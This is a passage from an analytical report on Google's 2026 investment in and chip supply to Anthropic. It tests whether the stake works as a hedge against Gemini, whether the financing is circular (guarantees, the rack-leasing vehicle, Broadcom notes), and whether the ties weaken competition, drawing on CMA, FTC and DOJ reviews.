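These figures make it unlikely that supplying Anthropic seriously held back Gemini in 2026. A smaller effect is possible, because nobody outside Google knows how quickly Gemini would have improved, or how many more customers it could have served, with the chips that went to Anthropic. The effect could be greater from 2027, when Anthropic's much larger TPU orders begin to arrive.

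## The view that Google is hedging against Gemini falling behind

Hedging might explain why Google bought shares in Anthropic, which selling chips does not. A hedge is an investment that gains value when another part of the owner's business does worse, as when an airline buys oil contracts that pay out if fuel prices rise. If Gemini loses customers to Claude, Google's shares in Anthropic and Anthropic's orders for Google's compute should grow in value.

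Google had some reason to want this protection in 2026. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic in "pole position" in the AI race, and in July Sundar Pichai conceded that Google had to catch up in coding. Axios added that Anthropic's lead could be fleeting, because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI infrastructure. Google had promised Anthropic up to half that amount, so Gemini was still much the larger bet. Nobody at Google has publicly called the investment a hedge, so the case for this view depends largely on whether the investment would work as one.

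### The size of the stake

Alphabet valued its investments in unnamed private companies at about $124.3 billion on 30 June 2026, according to Bloomberg's report on its second-quarter filing. Sina's Chinese summary of that report, *史上最赚钱的投资之一！谷歌对Anthropic持股价值已飙升至1240亿美元* (2026), cites a person familiar with the matter who said the figure was "mainly" Anthropic. The figure is therefore best read as an upper limit on the value of the Anthropic stake, although the summary's headline treats the whole sum as that stake.

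The number of shares gives a closer estimate. Google held about 1.65 billion shares just before the IPO. According to Cape Fear Advisors, investors in the May funding round paid $58.90 a share, adjusted for a later ten-for-one split. If Google held the same number of shares in June, they were worth about $97 billion. Nolan's estimate of $135 billion at the time was probably too high, because it applied Google's 14% stake to a valuation that seems to include shares Anthropic had yet to issue.

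Alphabet's filing also suggests that Google invested $10 billion in the May round. It shows Google's remaining commitment to Anthropic falling from $30 billion to $20 billion during the second quarter, Sina reports. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives a matching total of about $23 billion before the IPO and $33 billion after it.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Google's shares | Value |
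|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | $58.90 | About 1.65 billion | About $97 billion |
| 18 November, offering price | $83.00 | 1.77 billion | $147 billion |
| 20 November, close of trading | $88.91 | 1.77 billion | $158 billion |

Google already had most of its hedge when it made the April deal. About 1.1 billion of its Anthropic shares came from less than $4 billion invested between 2023 and 2025. Its three purchases in 2026 cost $30 billion and added roughly 690 million shares, or about 5% of the company. At the offering price, the whole stake was worth about $114 billion more than Google had paid, and most of that gain came from the earlier shares.

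### How Alphabet books the gains

While Anthropic was private, its shares had no daily market price. US accounting rules let an owner carry such shares at cost and revalue them when the company sells similar ones at a new price. Cape Fear Advisors reports that Amazon values its Anthropic preferred shares this way, and Alphabet probably does the same.

If Google bought a share for $25 in April and other investors paid $58.90 for one in May, Alphabet could add about $34 to its profit for the quarter without receiving any cash. Gains like this across all its holdings made up most of Alphabet's second-quarter profit, while its free cash flow was negative.

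The gains can also reverse. In the third quarter Alphabet had a net loss of $8.66 billion on its shareholdings, which reduced its net income by $6.7 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Cloud Revenue More Than Doubles as Net Income Falls* (2026). Anthropic was probably not the main cause, because it held no funding round that quarter and Amazon adjusted the value of its preferred shares in Anthropic by only $39 million. SpaceX, whose shares had traded publicly since June, is a more likely cause.

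Lichtenberg writes that Alphabet has reported an unrealised gain of $117 billion on its "private stake". At $58.90 a share, Alphabet's Anthropic holding was worth only about $74 billion more than it had cost by the end of September, so the $117 billion probably includes other companies.

Now that Anthropic is listed, Alphabet can value its stake every quarter using the market price. If the shares end December at their 20 November price, Alphabet will report a pre-tax gain of about $50 billion for the fourth quarter. A fall in the share price would likewise reduce its profit.

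To turn any of this into cash, Google would have to sell shares or borrow against them. Selling would end the hedge, and a very large sale could push the price down. Google also cannot freely resell the shares it bought in November.

### What Google recovers when a customer leaves Gemini

Suppose a customer moves one dollar of spending from Gemini to Claude. The amount Google recovers, as supplier and as shareholder, is:

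(compute cost × Google's share of that compute × Google's margin) + (Google's ownership share × Anthropic's profit)

Google loses whatever profit it would have made on the dollar from Gemini.

Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic 58 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 48 cents in the second, according to Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026). Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic. The cost figures are less certain than the ownership figure.

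Neither company discloses Google's share of Anthropic's compute, so this report uses a middle estimate of 25%. Google's minimum is 13.5% of all Anthropic's compute commitments, which is a reasonable low estimate because many of the other contracts have barely started. Its average yearly minimum of $16.5 billion is about 23% of the $70.7 billion that Anthropic has to pay suppliers in the twelve months after September. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) lists $29.2 billion of long-term commitments for 2027, when SpaceXAI could receive about $37 billion. If Google received 44% of the long-term money, the same share it has of the three big cloud commitments, it would receive 19% of the combined total.

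Parekh reports that roughly $400 billion of Anthropic's commitments involve TPUs. That is about 45% of the total, a high estimate of Google's share because much of the money goes to Broadcom and others. Google's share was probably no higher in the third quarter, when Anthropic spent about $9.8 billion on compute and infrastructure, including $5.0 billion on short-term capacity. If none of the short-term capacity came from Google, then Google and the other long-term suppliers together received less than half of the spending.

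Google Cloud's operating margin was 36% in the third quarter, but that covers everything it sells. The low and high margins, 25% and 50%, are assumptions.

Anthropic lost about 3 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter. That loss includes a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, without which the company would have made about 8 cents. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives adjusted margins of 15% for that quarter and 19% for the one before. These margins also exclude employees' stock pay, which is a real cost to shareholders, so 19 cents per dollar is a generous high estimate of Anthropic's profit.

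**Gemini's profit.** Alphabet does not publish a margin for Gemini. The table assumes 36 cents per dollar, the same as Google Cloud's average.

| Per dollar moved from Gemini to Claude | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's share of Anthropic's compute | 13.5% | 25% | 45% |
| Google's margin on that compute | 25% | 36% | 50% |
| Anthropic's profit | −3 cents | 8 cents | 19 cents |
| Google's profit on compute | 2.0 cents | 5.2 cents | 13.1 cents |
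| Google's part of Anthropic's profit | −0.4 cents | 1.1 cents | 2.5 cents |
| Total recovered | 1.6 cents | 6.3 cents | 15.6 cents |
| Gemini profit lost | 36 cents | 36 cents | 36 cents |
| Part of the loss recovered | 4% | 17% | 43% |

In the middle case, if $10 billion a year of spending moved from Gemini to Claude, Google would lose $3.6 billion of yearly profit and recover about $630 million, or roughly a sixth. About $520 million of that would come from selling compute and $110 million from owning shares, so the supply contract would protect Google's yearly profit about five times as much as the stake would.

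How much of its loss Google would recover depends heavily on Gemini's margin. At a 20% margin, Google would recover nearly a third of the loss, and at 60% it would recover about a tenth. It would break even only if the margin were about 6%.

The 58 cents includes training and research costs, which do not rise with each sale. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of the $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of the year went to serving customers. On that basis, an extra dollar of Claude sales might need only about 15 cents of compute, leaving up to 85 cents before other costs. Google's recovery would then roughly double, to almost 13 cents. But Gemini's training costs also do not fall when it loses a customer. If Gemini also needs 15 cents of compute per dollar of sales, Google loses 85 cents on each dollar of lost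 sales and recovers 15% of that loss, which is close to the middle estimate.

Two other effects could make the hedge better than it appears in the table. First, Google keeps a fee, which averaged about 16 cents on the dollar in 2025, when it sells Claude through its own cloud. If that fee is nearly all profit, Google would recover about 22 cents in total, or roughly three-fifths of its loss, when a customer switches models but stays on Google Cloud. Google can earn the fee without owning any Anthropic shares. Second, compute is scarce, so Google could rent out the chips it no longer needs for Gemini.

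A price war would weaken the hedge. The calculation assumes that Anthropic gains a dollar of revenue for every dollar Gemini loses, but customers may switch because Claude has become cheaper, in which case Anthropic would gain less. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

The hedge looks far better if Gemini's lost profit is compared with the rise in the value of Google's stake in Anthropic. At the offering price, Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about 16 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. If that ratio held, another $10 billion of yearly revenue would add about $160 billion to Anthropic's value and $22 billion to Google's stake, six times the $3.6 billion in profit that Gemini lost.

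However, the $3.6 billion is a single year's loss, while a share price reflects all the profit investors expect in future. Assuming investors value Gemini's profit at 20 times its yearly amount, losing it would take $72 billion off Alphabet's value, and the stake would cover about 30% of that.

### When Claude takes business from OpenAI

When a dollar of spending moves from OpenAI to Claude, Google earns the same 6.3 cents in the middle case, with a range of 1.6 to 15.6 cents, but loses no Gemini profit. If $10 billion a year moved this way, Google would gain about $630 million a year.

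Parekh reports that OpenAI now plans to buy TPUs, so Google may no longer be entirely indifferent when OpenAI loses business to Claude. If OpenAI spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, and 5% of that went to Google, Google would lose about 1 cent of profit from OpenAI when the dollar moved to Claude. In the middle case, Google would still gain overall.

Most of Claude's revenue could therefore be good for Google even if some of it is taken from Gemini. In the middle case, Google gains overall as long as less than about 17% of Claude's revenue would otherwise have gone to Gemini. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, that 17% is about $12 billion a year. There is no good public estimate of how much Gemini has lost, but evidence from business customers in the spring showed Anthropic gaining on OpenAI.

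### The limits of a small stake

Under its agreement with Anthropic, Google can own no more than 14.99% of the company. If Claude and Gemini had the same profit margin, Google's stake would recover at most about 15% of the profit Gemini lost to Claude. It currently recovers about 3%, because Anthropic earns so little.

A defender of the hedge can answer that the shares give Google a portion of all of Anthropic's profit, including profit from customers who would never have bought Gemini. If Claude opened up large new markets, even a small stake could pay more than Gemini lost. For example, if Anthropic earned $50 billion a year and Gemini had lost $5 billion of yearly profit to it, Google's 13.4% share of Anthropic's profit would be $6.7 billion. Anthropic is far from earning $50 billion a year now, but its share price suggests that investors expect very large profits.

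The shares also protect Google against only one rival, Anthropic. If OpenAI overtook both companies, Gemini would lose customers and Google's stake in Anthropic would probably lose value too. A general fall in demand for AI would hurt Gemini, Google Cloud and the stake at once.

### Whether Google's money strengthens Claude

Google's investment differs from a normal hedge because it could increase the risk it covers. The money could help Anthropic build a better Claude and take more of Gemini's customers, whereas an airline that buys oil contracts does not make fuel much more expensive.

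Google's purchases in 2026 gave it about 5% more of Anthropic. If Anthropic keeps up its third-quarter pace of sales and earns 8 cents of profit per dollar, that extra stake's share of the profit is roughly $280 million a year. In the middle case, Google loses about 30 cents, after what it recovers, on every dollar of spending that moves from Gemini to Claude. If its investment caused just $1 billion a year of extra spending to move, Google would lose about $300 million a year in profit, more than the new shares' part of Anthropic's earnings.

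The best reply is that Anthropic could have raised the money elsewhere. By the summer of 2026 it had raised about $133 billion, according to Webull, including $23 billion (about 17%) from Google. In April, venture capital firms were reportedly offering to invest at more than twice the valuation Google paid. By the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, over four times what Google has invested in total. Epoch AI also concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on how fast Anthropic's compute grows. If Google had refused in April, other investors would probably have bought the shares, leaving Google with a smaller stake in much the same competitor.

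This reply is weaker for chips, which Anthropic could not have replaced so easily during a shortage. It is also weaker for Google's early investments, which began when Anthropic was worth only a few billion dollars. Those investments bought most of the shares Google now holds, and they probably strengthened Anthropic more per dollar than anything Google invested in 2026.

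## The view that the money travels in a circle

Google and Anthropic signed both their investment and compute agreements in March 2026. Critics call the arrangement circular financing. If Anthropic could not have paid for the compute without Google's money, Google's sales are weaker than they look.

### The critics' case

Suppose Google pays $10 billion for Anthropic shares and Anthropic spends it all on Google's cloud. Google gets its cash back, minus the cost of running the chips. It also has $10 billion of extra sales and a larger stake in Anthropic. Anthropic has more computing capacity, which helps it sell more of Claude and raise money at a higher valuation. Google can then report a gain on its shares.

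Xinhua reported that Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while Anthropic's rose from $1.4 billion to $17.0 billion, according to Rijo. In its second-quarter report, Alphabet (2026) also recorded $77.5 billion of unrealised gains on private holdings that consisted mainly of one unnamed company.

Roytburg described this in July as the same dollars going in a loop. Other critics worry more about how much depends on a few companies. Robert Leitao, a managing partner at Rothschild, called the financing a rather concentrated bet on whether two companies can earn enough to support it. Cailianshe's *Anthropic上市文件披露* (2026), a Chinese news report on the prospectus, quotes Leitao and treats Broadcom's dealings with Anthropic as a typical case of circular spending. It also quotes Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research, who said Nvidia was using a lot of its own money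 to support chip sales and that Broadcom had to follow.

Smalera (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1* that the writer Ed Zitron argued that Anthropic's projected operating profit for the second quarter reflected favourable accounting for compute, not a lasting margin. Anthropic made a larger profit that quarter than it had projected, but made a loss in the next. The loss supports Zitron's doubt about how long the profit would last, but not his claim about accounting.

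### Real sales and empty ones

In many ordinary sales, the seller lends the buyer the money. A van maker that lends a customer the price of a van has made a real sale if the customer has parcels to deliver and earns enough to repay the loan. If the customer has no parcels and took the van only because the loan was on offer, the van maker will probably get back a used van instead of its money.

The test for Anthropic is whether people outside the circle pay for what it does with the chips, and whether it could have bought the chips without its suppliers' help.

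US accounting rules limit the revenue a supplier can report from the simplest kind of circular deal. A supplier can record a sale only if the contract has commercial substance and the customer will probably pay. If the supplier gives its customer money and gets nothing of equal value in return, it generally has to treat the payment as a discount and report less revenue. Google could have hidden a discount by overpaying for Anthropic's shares, but it paid only about $25 a share in the spring, while investors in May paid $58.90.

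The rules on disclosure are looser. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* sets out what each party must report. A guarantor must state the most it could have to pay, before subtracting anything it might recover. A supplier must report its total backlog but need not name the customers. An owner of private shares can report them as part of a larger total. If a separate company borrows the money, the debt appears on the balance sheet of whichever party controls that company and bears its main risks or rewards, and the other parties report only their own part.

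A company is also more likely to name a partner that matters a lot to its own investors. Destiny Tech100, a small fund, named Anthropic when it disclosed a $100 million holding. Alphabet calls the recipient of its $20.0 billion funding commitment "a private company". Cape Fear Advisors adds that Anthropic's prospectus defines related parties by their voting shares, which leaves Google out of that part of the document. Investors therefore have to read several companies' filings together to trace the circle.

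### Google's guarantees on the buildings

The most complicated loans in the circle pay for the Fluidstack data centres and the TPUs inside them. Lenders for the buildings rely on Google's promise to cover rent that Fluidstack cannot pay.

Lenders wanted that promise because the other companies were hard to trust with billions of dollars. Fluidstack is a startup, and several of the developers used to mine cryptocurrency. Anubhav Arora of Fitch Ratings said Fitch "relies heavily" on Google's guarantees when it gives these projects investment-grade ratings, according to Wallstreetcn's *Google's Off-Balance Sheet Guarantees Surge Sixfold in Nine Months to $43.8 Billion* (2026). Epoch AI calculates that the five sites for Anthropic have borrowed about $15.2 billion with Google's support.

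The guarantees have grown very quickly.

| Date | Most that Google could have to pay |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | $6.5 billion |
| 31 December 2025 | $16.9 billion |
| 30 June 2026 | $43.8 billion |
| 30 September 2026 | $48.0 billion |

The June figure became public in July, when reports rounded it to $44 billion. Sean (2026) gives the September figure in *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* and reports that Google had promised another $27.7 billion. Not all of this is for Anthropic. By August the guarantees covered about ten projects with 2.4 gigawatts of capacity, while Anthropic's five sites have 1.43 gigawatts.

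If Fluidstack defaults, Google can take over the lease and either use the building or rent it to someone else. In some cases it can make a single payment to end the guarantee. The guarantees last up to 15 years and shrink as tenants pay their rent. In June, Alphabet estimated its likely cost at $815 million, less than 2% of the maximum. That estimate depends on Alphabet's own assumptions about how likely a default is and how much it would recover.

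In return, Google holds warrants, or rights to buy shares at a set price, that could give it 14% of TeraWulf and 5.4% of Cipher Digital, another developer. Hut 8 gave Google no warrants, even though that deal would require Google to make every payment on a 15-year lease if Fluidstack defaulted. Wallstreetcn cites people familiar with the matter who said Google is unlikely to agree to such terms again.

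### The vehicle that owns the racks

The chips inside the buildings have separate financing through AI XPV Platform, which leases the racks to Anthropic. Early reports put the deal at about $36 billion, and the final debt was $34.5 billion. Apollo, which led the lenders with Blackstone, also holds most or all of roughly $800 million in shares. Broadcom guarantees the chip financing, although press reports in June connected the $35 billion sum with Google's guarantees.

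Senior lenders put up $30 billion, of which $6 billion pays one percentage point more than US government bonds and $24 billion pays 5.75%. Junior lenders put up the other $4.5 billion. They earn a higher rate, 8.5%, because they are repaid only after the senior lenders and have no guarantee from Broadcom.

Broadcom reported in June that its guarantee could cost it at most $29 billion. Its filing refers only to "a customer" and does not name Anthropic. The exposure grows as the racks arrive and falls as Anthropic pays rent.

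The gap between the two interest rates roughly indicates the guarantee's value. If the $24 billion had cost 8.5% instead of 5.75%, the vehicle would have paid about $660 million more in interest a year. Anthropic spent more than that on compute every week in the third quarter. Epoch AI points out that the gap overstates the guarantee's value, since the senior lenders are also repaid first. The guarantee may still have been essential, because without it few lenders might have offered $30 billion at a reasonable rate.

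### Broadcom's notes

Broadcom's other arrangement with Anthropic is closer to what the critics describe. Broadcom supplies equipment, and Anthropic can pay up to $42 billion of the rent with notes, which are promises to pay later. Rijo found in the prospectus exhibits that Anthropic can never take the $42 billion as cash.

The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them while in breach of the agreement. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter. A $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years at 9%, or about $1.90 billion at 13%.

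The notes can also convert into Anthropic shares, and Broadcom can bring in another investor to finance them. They could cover about a third of the $125.2 billion in rent that Anthropic has agreed to pay over five years. Before the IPO, Anthropic said it did not expect to issue any notes until the listing was complete. With its cash and access to investors, it could probably borrow at less than 9%, so the notes may be most useful to it in a bad year.

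In a very bad year, though, Anthropic might lose access to the notes. Cailianshe reports that this could happen if Anthropic missed certain payments, and that it could also have to pay much of its remaining rent at once. Anthropic has also put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom and may have to add more.

### Who loses if Anthropic cannot pay

If Anthropic stopped paying rent on the racks, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale. The money from a sale would go first to the senior lenders, and Broadcom would then cover whatever they were still owed, up to its limit. The table shows who would bear the loss if Anthropic defaulted with all $34.5 billion of the debt unpaid. The debt arrives in stages, so the sums at risk would usually be smaller.

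| Loss, by price the racks fetch | $32 billion | $15 billion | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle's shareholders | $0.8 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Junior lenders | $2.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Broadcom | None | $15 billion | $29 billion |
| Senior lenders | None | None | $1 billion |

At the data centres, Fluidstack would lose its main source of rent, and Google would be next in line to pay. Google's guarantee normally protects the developer and its lenders, so they would lose money only if the rent owed exceeded the guarantee's limits. The order in which companies bear the losses is different while a building is unfinished. At Lake Mariner, for example, Google's guarantee starts only when the lease does, and TeraWulf has promised to pay for completing the buildings.

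Google would also lose as a shareholder, because Anthropic's creditors are paid before its shareholders. Google's stake was worth about $158 billion on 20 November, more than three times its guarantees at the end of September. Google would have to find new customers, too, for the capacity Anthropic had promised to pay for. Broadcom has less at stake but is a much smaller company. Its guarantee and the notes could together reach $71 billion, nearly seven times the cash its business generated in the quarter to early May.

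How bad this would be depends on why Anthropic failed. If it lost its customers to Google or OpenAI, those companies would need more compute, and Google could quickly fill the buildings and use the racks. If demand for AI fell everywhere, the guarantors would have to pay the most and would recover the least, because used chips would be cheap and empty data centres common.

### How much Anthropic depends on its suppliers' money

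Google's first $10 billion in 2026 would cover about 8% of the $121.3 billion minimum Anthropic must pay it. Everything Google has invested since 2023, about $33 billion, would cover 27%, enough for two years of average payments on a contract that lasts more than seven years.

The view that the money travels in a circle looks stronger over a shorter period. Google had invested $20 billion in 2026 by the end of June, counting its probable purchase in May. Anthropic's compute bill from all its suppliers was about $18.8 billion for the first nine months of the year. Google has therefore very probably paid Anthropic more in 2026 than Anthropic has paid Google.

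But Anthropic could have paid those bills from its sales. Revenue for the nine months was $33.2 billion, about 1.8 times the cost of compute. In the third quarter alone, revenue was $16.96 billion and compute cost $9.86 billion. Google's purchases of Claude were too small to explain much of that revenue. Anthropic had also not used any of Google's further financing as of 30 June.

A larger share of Anthropic's savings came from its suppliers. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, after raising about $110 billion since February. Google, Amazon and possibly other large cloud companies provided $30 billion of the money raised, or 27%. *Anthropic IPO Preview* notes that the February round also included part of the $15 billion promised by Microsoft and Nvidia. If the round included all $15 billion, the suppliers' share was 41%. Three memory-chip makers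 also invested in May, but the amounts are not public.

Subtracting the full $45 billion from its suppliers would leave Anthropic with $86.9 billion. It owed suppliers $70.7 billion for compute in the twelve months after September, which it could have paid from the remaining money without any new revenue.

The next table is a harsher test. It adds the $70.7 billion to Anthropic's other costs and holds both constant. Those other costs ran at about $23 billion a year in the third quarter, excluding the donation charge.

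| Yearly revenue | Yearly shortfall | How long $131.9 billion would last | How long $86.9 billion would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| $68 billion, the third-quarter pace | $26 billion | About 5 years | Over 3 years |
| $34 billion, half that pace | $60 billion | Just over 2 years | About 18 months |
| None | $93 billion | 17 months | 11 months |

Anthropic raised about $117 billion more in November, $26 billion of it from suppliers, which lengthens these times. It can also lengthen them by canceling the SpaceXAI contracts. But its compute bills will rise, which shortens the times. The first year's $70.7 billion is only about 8% of everything it has committed to pay.

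Anthropic can therefore survive a bad year or two without its suppliers' help, but it cannot pay for all the computing capacity it has ordered unless it keeps growing. Even at its October run rate of $81 billion, the coming year's compute would cost 87% of its revenue. Broadcom acknowledged the risk in an April filing, writing that Anthropic's use of the capacity was "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success".

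Google's growth depends less on Anthropic than the critics imply. Google Cloud's quarterly revenue rose by about $15.5 billion in a year. Anthropic spent about $4.9 billion in the third quarter on compute other than short-term capacity. Even if all of that went to Google, and Anthropic had spent nothing there a year earlier, it would explain less than a third of the increase. If Google received a quarter of Anthropic's full compute bill, the middle estimate used for the hedge, that would explain about 16%. Anthropic's share could be larger if Google also booked sales of TPUs to leasing companies, since those sales would not appear in Anthropic's compute bill until it paid rent.

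Google's gains on its Anthropic shares do not come mainly from its own money either. Robert Willens was concerned that Google and Amazon could influence the value of something they own. But four investment firms led the May round, and at least $50 billion of the $65 billion came from investors other than the large cloud companies. The stock market has set the share price since November.

### What the companies and analysts reply

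The companies say that customer demand is driving the deals. Anthropic (2026) described its April agreement with Google and Broadcom as part of a "disciplined approach to scaling infrastructure" to serve a fast-growing customer base. In Apollo's (2026) announcement of the rack financing, Won Kim, who runs Broadcom's AI infrastructure partnerships, said that demand for compute was "growing faster than traditional capital markets can accommodate", and Apollo partner Jamshid Ehsani emphasised the "contracted cash flows" from such deals.

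A contract gives lenders a right to payment but doesn't ensure that Anthropic can pay. Anthropic's sales support the companies' case better, but they were much smaller when the companies arranged some of this finance. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was below $9 billion in November 2025, when it announced the building programme.

Jordan Chalfin, who leads technology research at the credit research firm CreditSights, sees little reason to worry about the size of Google's guarantees. Chalfin said their size reflects the largest possible loss, and that Google could usually take over a lease and gain scarce capacity. People familiar with Google's decisions also told *The Information* that the company expects TPU sales to bring in far more than the guarantees could cost. Both arguments are convincing while compute is scarce, but they would be much weaker in a general slump, when Google would have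 less use for the buildings and fewer buyers for its chips.

Joe Allen of Bright Meadow said in June that the question was now whether there was enough infrastructure to meet demand, not whether demand existed, 凤凰网 reported. Christina Minnis of Goldman Sachs agreed that the industry was somewhat concentrated but said many new companies were joining it. Goldman Sachs advised Apollo on the rack financing and was a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, so it had a financial interest in the building programme.

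Epoch AI gives the best independent evidence against the charge. It notes that the junior lenders put $4.5 billion into the racks without Broadcom's guarantee, relying instead on Anthropic's rent and the value of the chips. They made a commercial judgement knowing they could lose everything they lent, though they supplied only 13% of the debt.

### Where the criticism holds

The charge that Google is buying its own sales is mostly wrong. Customers outside the circle pay Anthropic more in total than it spends on compute, and in May it raised far more from other investors than from Google. Anthropic would very probably have bought a great deal of compute without Google's investment.

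The critics have a better case on the guarantees. Without the guarantees, the Fluidstack sites would probably have opened later, on a smaller scale or with more expensive loans. Some TPU sales in 2026 therefore depended on financing from Google and Broadcom, even though Anthropic had a real use for the chips.

They are also right that Google's risk is concentrated. If Anthropic failed, Google would lose sales, as a supplier normally does when a customer fails, but it would also lose much of the value of its stake and might have to pay rent on buildings it had never planned to use. Alphabet reports these risks in different parts of its accounts, so its shareholders cannot easily add them up.

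## The view that the ties weaken competition or Anthropic's independence

Critics argue that Google has less reason to compete hard with Anthropic because it shares in Anthropic's profit. They also argue that Google can influence Anthropic, even without a vote, because Anthropic needs Google's chips and has relied on its money.

The ties could weaken competition without reducing Anthropic's independence, or the reverse. A company might compete less aggressively with a rival it partly owns but cannot control, while a supplier with no shares in a customer can still put pressure on it. The US government's 2023 merger guidelines treat both weaker competition and influence over a rival as possible harms from a minority stake, along with access to the rival's confidential information.

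### Google's incentive to compete with Claude

On the middle estimates used to test the hedge, Google would earn about 36 cents of profit on each dollar of sales that moved from Claude to Gemini, but it would lose about 6 cents that it had been earning through Anthropic, mostly from renting out compute. Google's ties to Anthropic therefore reduce its incentive to win Claude's customers by about a sixth. The shares alone reduce it by only 3%. On the high estimates, the ties reduce it by 43%, which would be a serious concern.

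Google would also gain little by raising Gemini's price. If the increase cost it $100 of sales, it would lose $36 of profit. If half of those sales went to Claude and half to OpenAI, Google would recover about $3 through Anthropic. It would recover more if Claude were the only good alternative to Gemini, so OpenAI's strength limits the harm. Anthropic has no known stake in Google, so ownership gives it no reason to compete less aggressively with Gemini.

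A company that owns part of a leading AI developer might also spend less on its own models. In internal documents from 2024 or earlier, FTC staff found that executives at one cloud company agreed that "double-spend[ing]" on generative AI made no sense when they had already invested in a developer. The staff removed the company's name, which could be Google, Amazon or Microsoft. Amazon or Microsoft seems more likely because Google had already launched Gemini by December 2023.

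Google does not appear to have held back from competing with Anthropic since then. Google DeepMind still has priority access to Google's chips, and price cuts reduced Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Competition from OpenAI may explain many of the cuts, but they are hard to reconcile with a market in which the leading companies avoid competing hard with each other.

The ties might pose a greater risk to other AI developers. FTC staff warned that a cloud company could limit the compute it sells to developers in which it has not invested. One cloud company wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed short bursts of GPU capacity. Anthropic's large orders probably add to Google's shortage of capacity, but they would even if Google owned no Anthropic shares.

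### The British decision of November 2024

The CMA invited comments on the partnership in July 2024 and opened a formal inquiry in October, according to its *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024) page. On 19 November it decided that it had no power to review the partnership as a merger.

UK law allows such a review only if a deal brings two businesses under common ownership or control and passes a test based on turnover or share of supply. The lowest level of control is "material influence", the ability to affect the other company's policy in the market. An investor can have it without any votes. For example, a lender might threaten to withdraw a loan unless the company changed its plans. The CMA can also consider whether a company would avoid a strategy because it expected a conflict with its investor.

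The CMA concluded that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google's shares carried no votes, and it could not appoint directors. It had a right to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, but other investors had the same or similar rights and might want different things. Anthropic also bought most of its compute elsewhere, sold Claude through several channels and raised money from a range of investors. None of the contracts required Google's consent to Anthropic's commercial decisions.

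The most useful evidence came from the two companies' internal documents. The CMA reviewed many of them and found frequent contact, mostly technical and about the compute and distribution agreements. It found no evidence that Anthropic was deferring to Google's interests in practice. Anthropic was much smaller in 2024 and Google was one of a few large investors, so that was a likely time for any influence from Google's money to show.

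The CMA's decision gives little evidence about whether Google competes less hard with Claude. The CMA did not find that it had the power to review the partnership, so it did not examine the effect on competition.

The decision also applied only to the partnership "in its current form", and the partnership has since changed a great deal. The CMA relied on Amazon being Anthropic's primary cloud provider, but Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google is now larger than its commitment to Amazon. Anthropic's UK turnover was below the £70 million threshold in 2024, but the company has grown so much that it would probably meet a turnover test today. A new review would therefore depend mainly on how much influence Google has over Anthropic.

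Both companies welcomed the CMA's decision to clear the deal. Anthropic called its independence "a core attribute", and a Google spokesperson said, "we don't demand exclusive tech rights", according to TechRepublic's *CMA Clears Alphabet-Anthropic Deal of Competition Risks*.

### The FTC staff report of January 2025

The FTC studied Anthropic's partnerships with Google and Amazon, and OpenAI's with Microsoft. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information from companies without accusing them of anything. Its staff therefore did not apply a legal test or reach a conclusion on whether anyone had broken the law. They wrote that a judgement about competition would need evidence from other companies in the market.

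The staff instead raised concerns that the partnerships could limit other developers' access to compute and skilled engineers, make it harder for Anthropic and OpenAI to change suppliers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about their partners. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in the announcement that such partnerships "can create lock-in".

Not all five commissioners accepted this analysis. Ferguson agreed with only part of the report and wrote that AI could be "a driving force for innovation" (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). Melissa Holyoak, who joined that statement, dissented from the section on possible harms. By August 2025, lawyers at the firm Troutman Pepper Locke thought the report's significance under the Trump administration was uncertain (*Cloud and Competition Policy*, 2025).

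The report is good evidence of what partnerships like these can contain, but much weaker evidence about Google, because the staff withheld most names to protect confidential information and many findings apply to "at least one" partnership.

### The search case

The US Justice Department (DOJ) came closest to forcing Google to sell its Anthropic shares. In August 2024 a federal court found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in internet search and search text advertising, in breach of section 2 of the Sherman Act. That November, the DOJ and a group of states proposed remedies that would have made Google give up its investments in AI companies, so that it could not use them to protect its search business.

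In February 2025, an AI company that Google had backed objected to a forced sale. Mintz (2025), a law firm's account, does not name the company, but the description fits Anthropic. The company argued that a sale would lower its market value and make it harder to develop new products. It said its "much larger rivals" would then gain market power, the harm the government wanted to prevent.

The DOJ dropped the proposal in March. According to its *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), evidence gathered for the case showed a risk of "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space". The DOJ was still concerned that Google could use its capital to influence AI companies, so it asked that Google give 30 days' notice before buying any interest in a company that controlled a generative AI product.

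Judge Amit Mehta also refused this request in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* of 2 September 2025. A court can forbid a company from repeating its illegal acts or committing similar ones, but it cannot try to prevent every possible future breach of competition law. Google had broken the law through exclusive agreements with phone makers, browser developers and mobile networks. None of the court's findings against it involved an acquisition or joint venture, so Mehta ruled that the notice requirement was not closely enough connected to what Google had done wrong.

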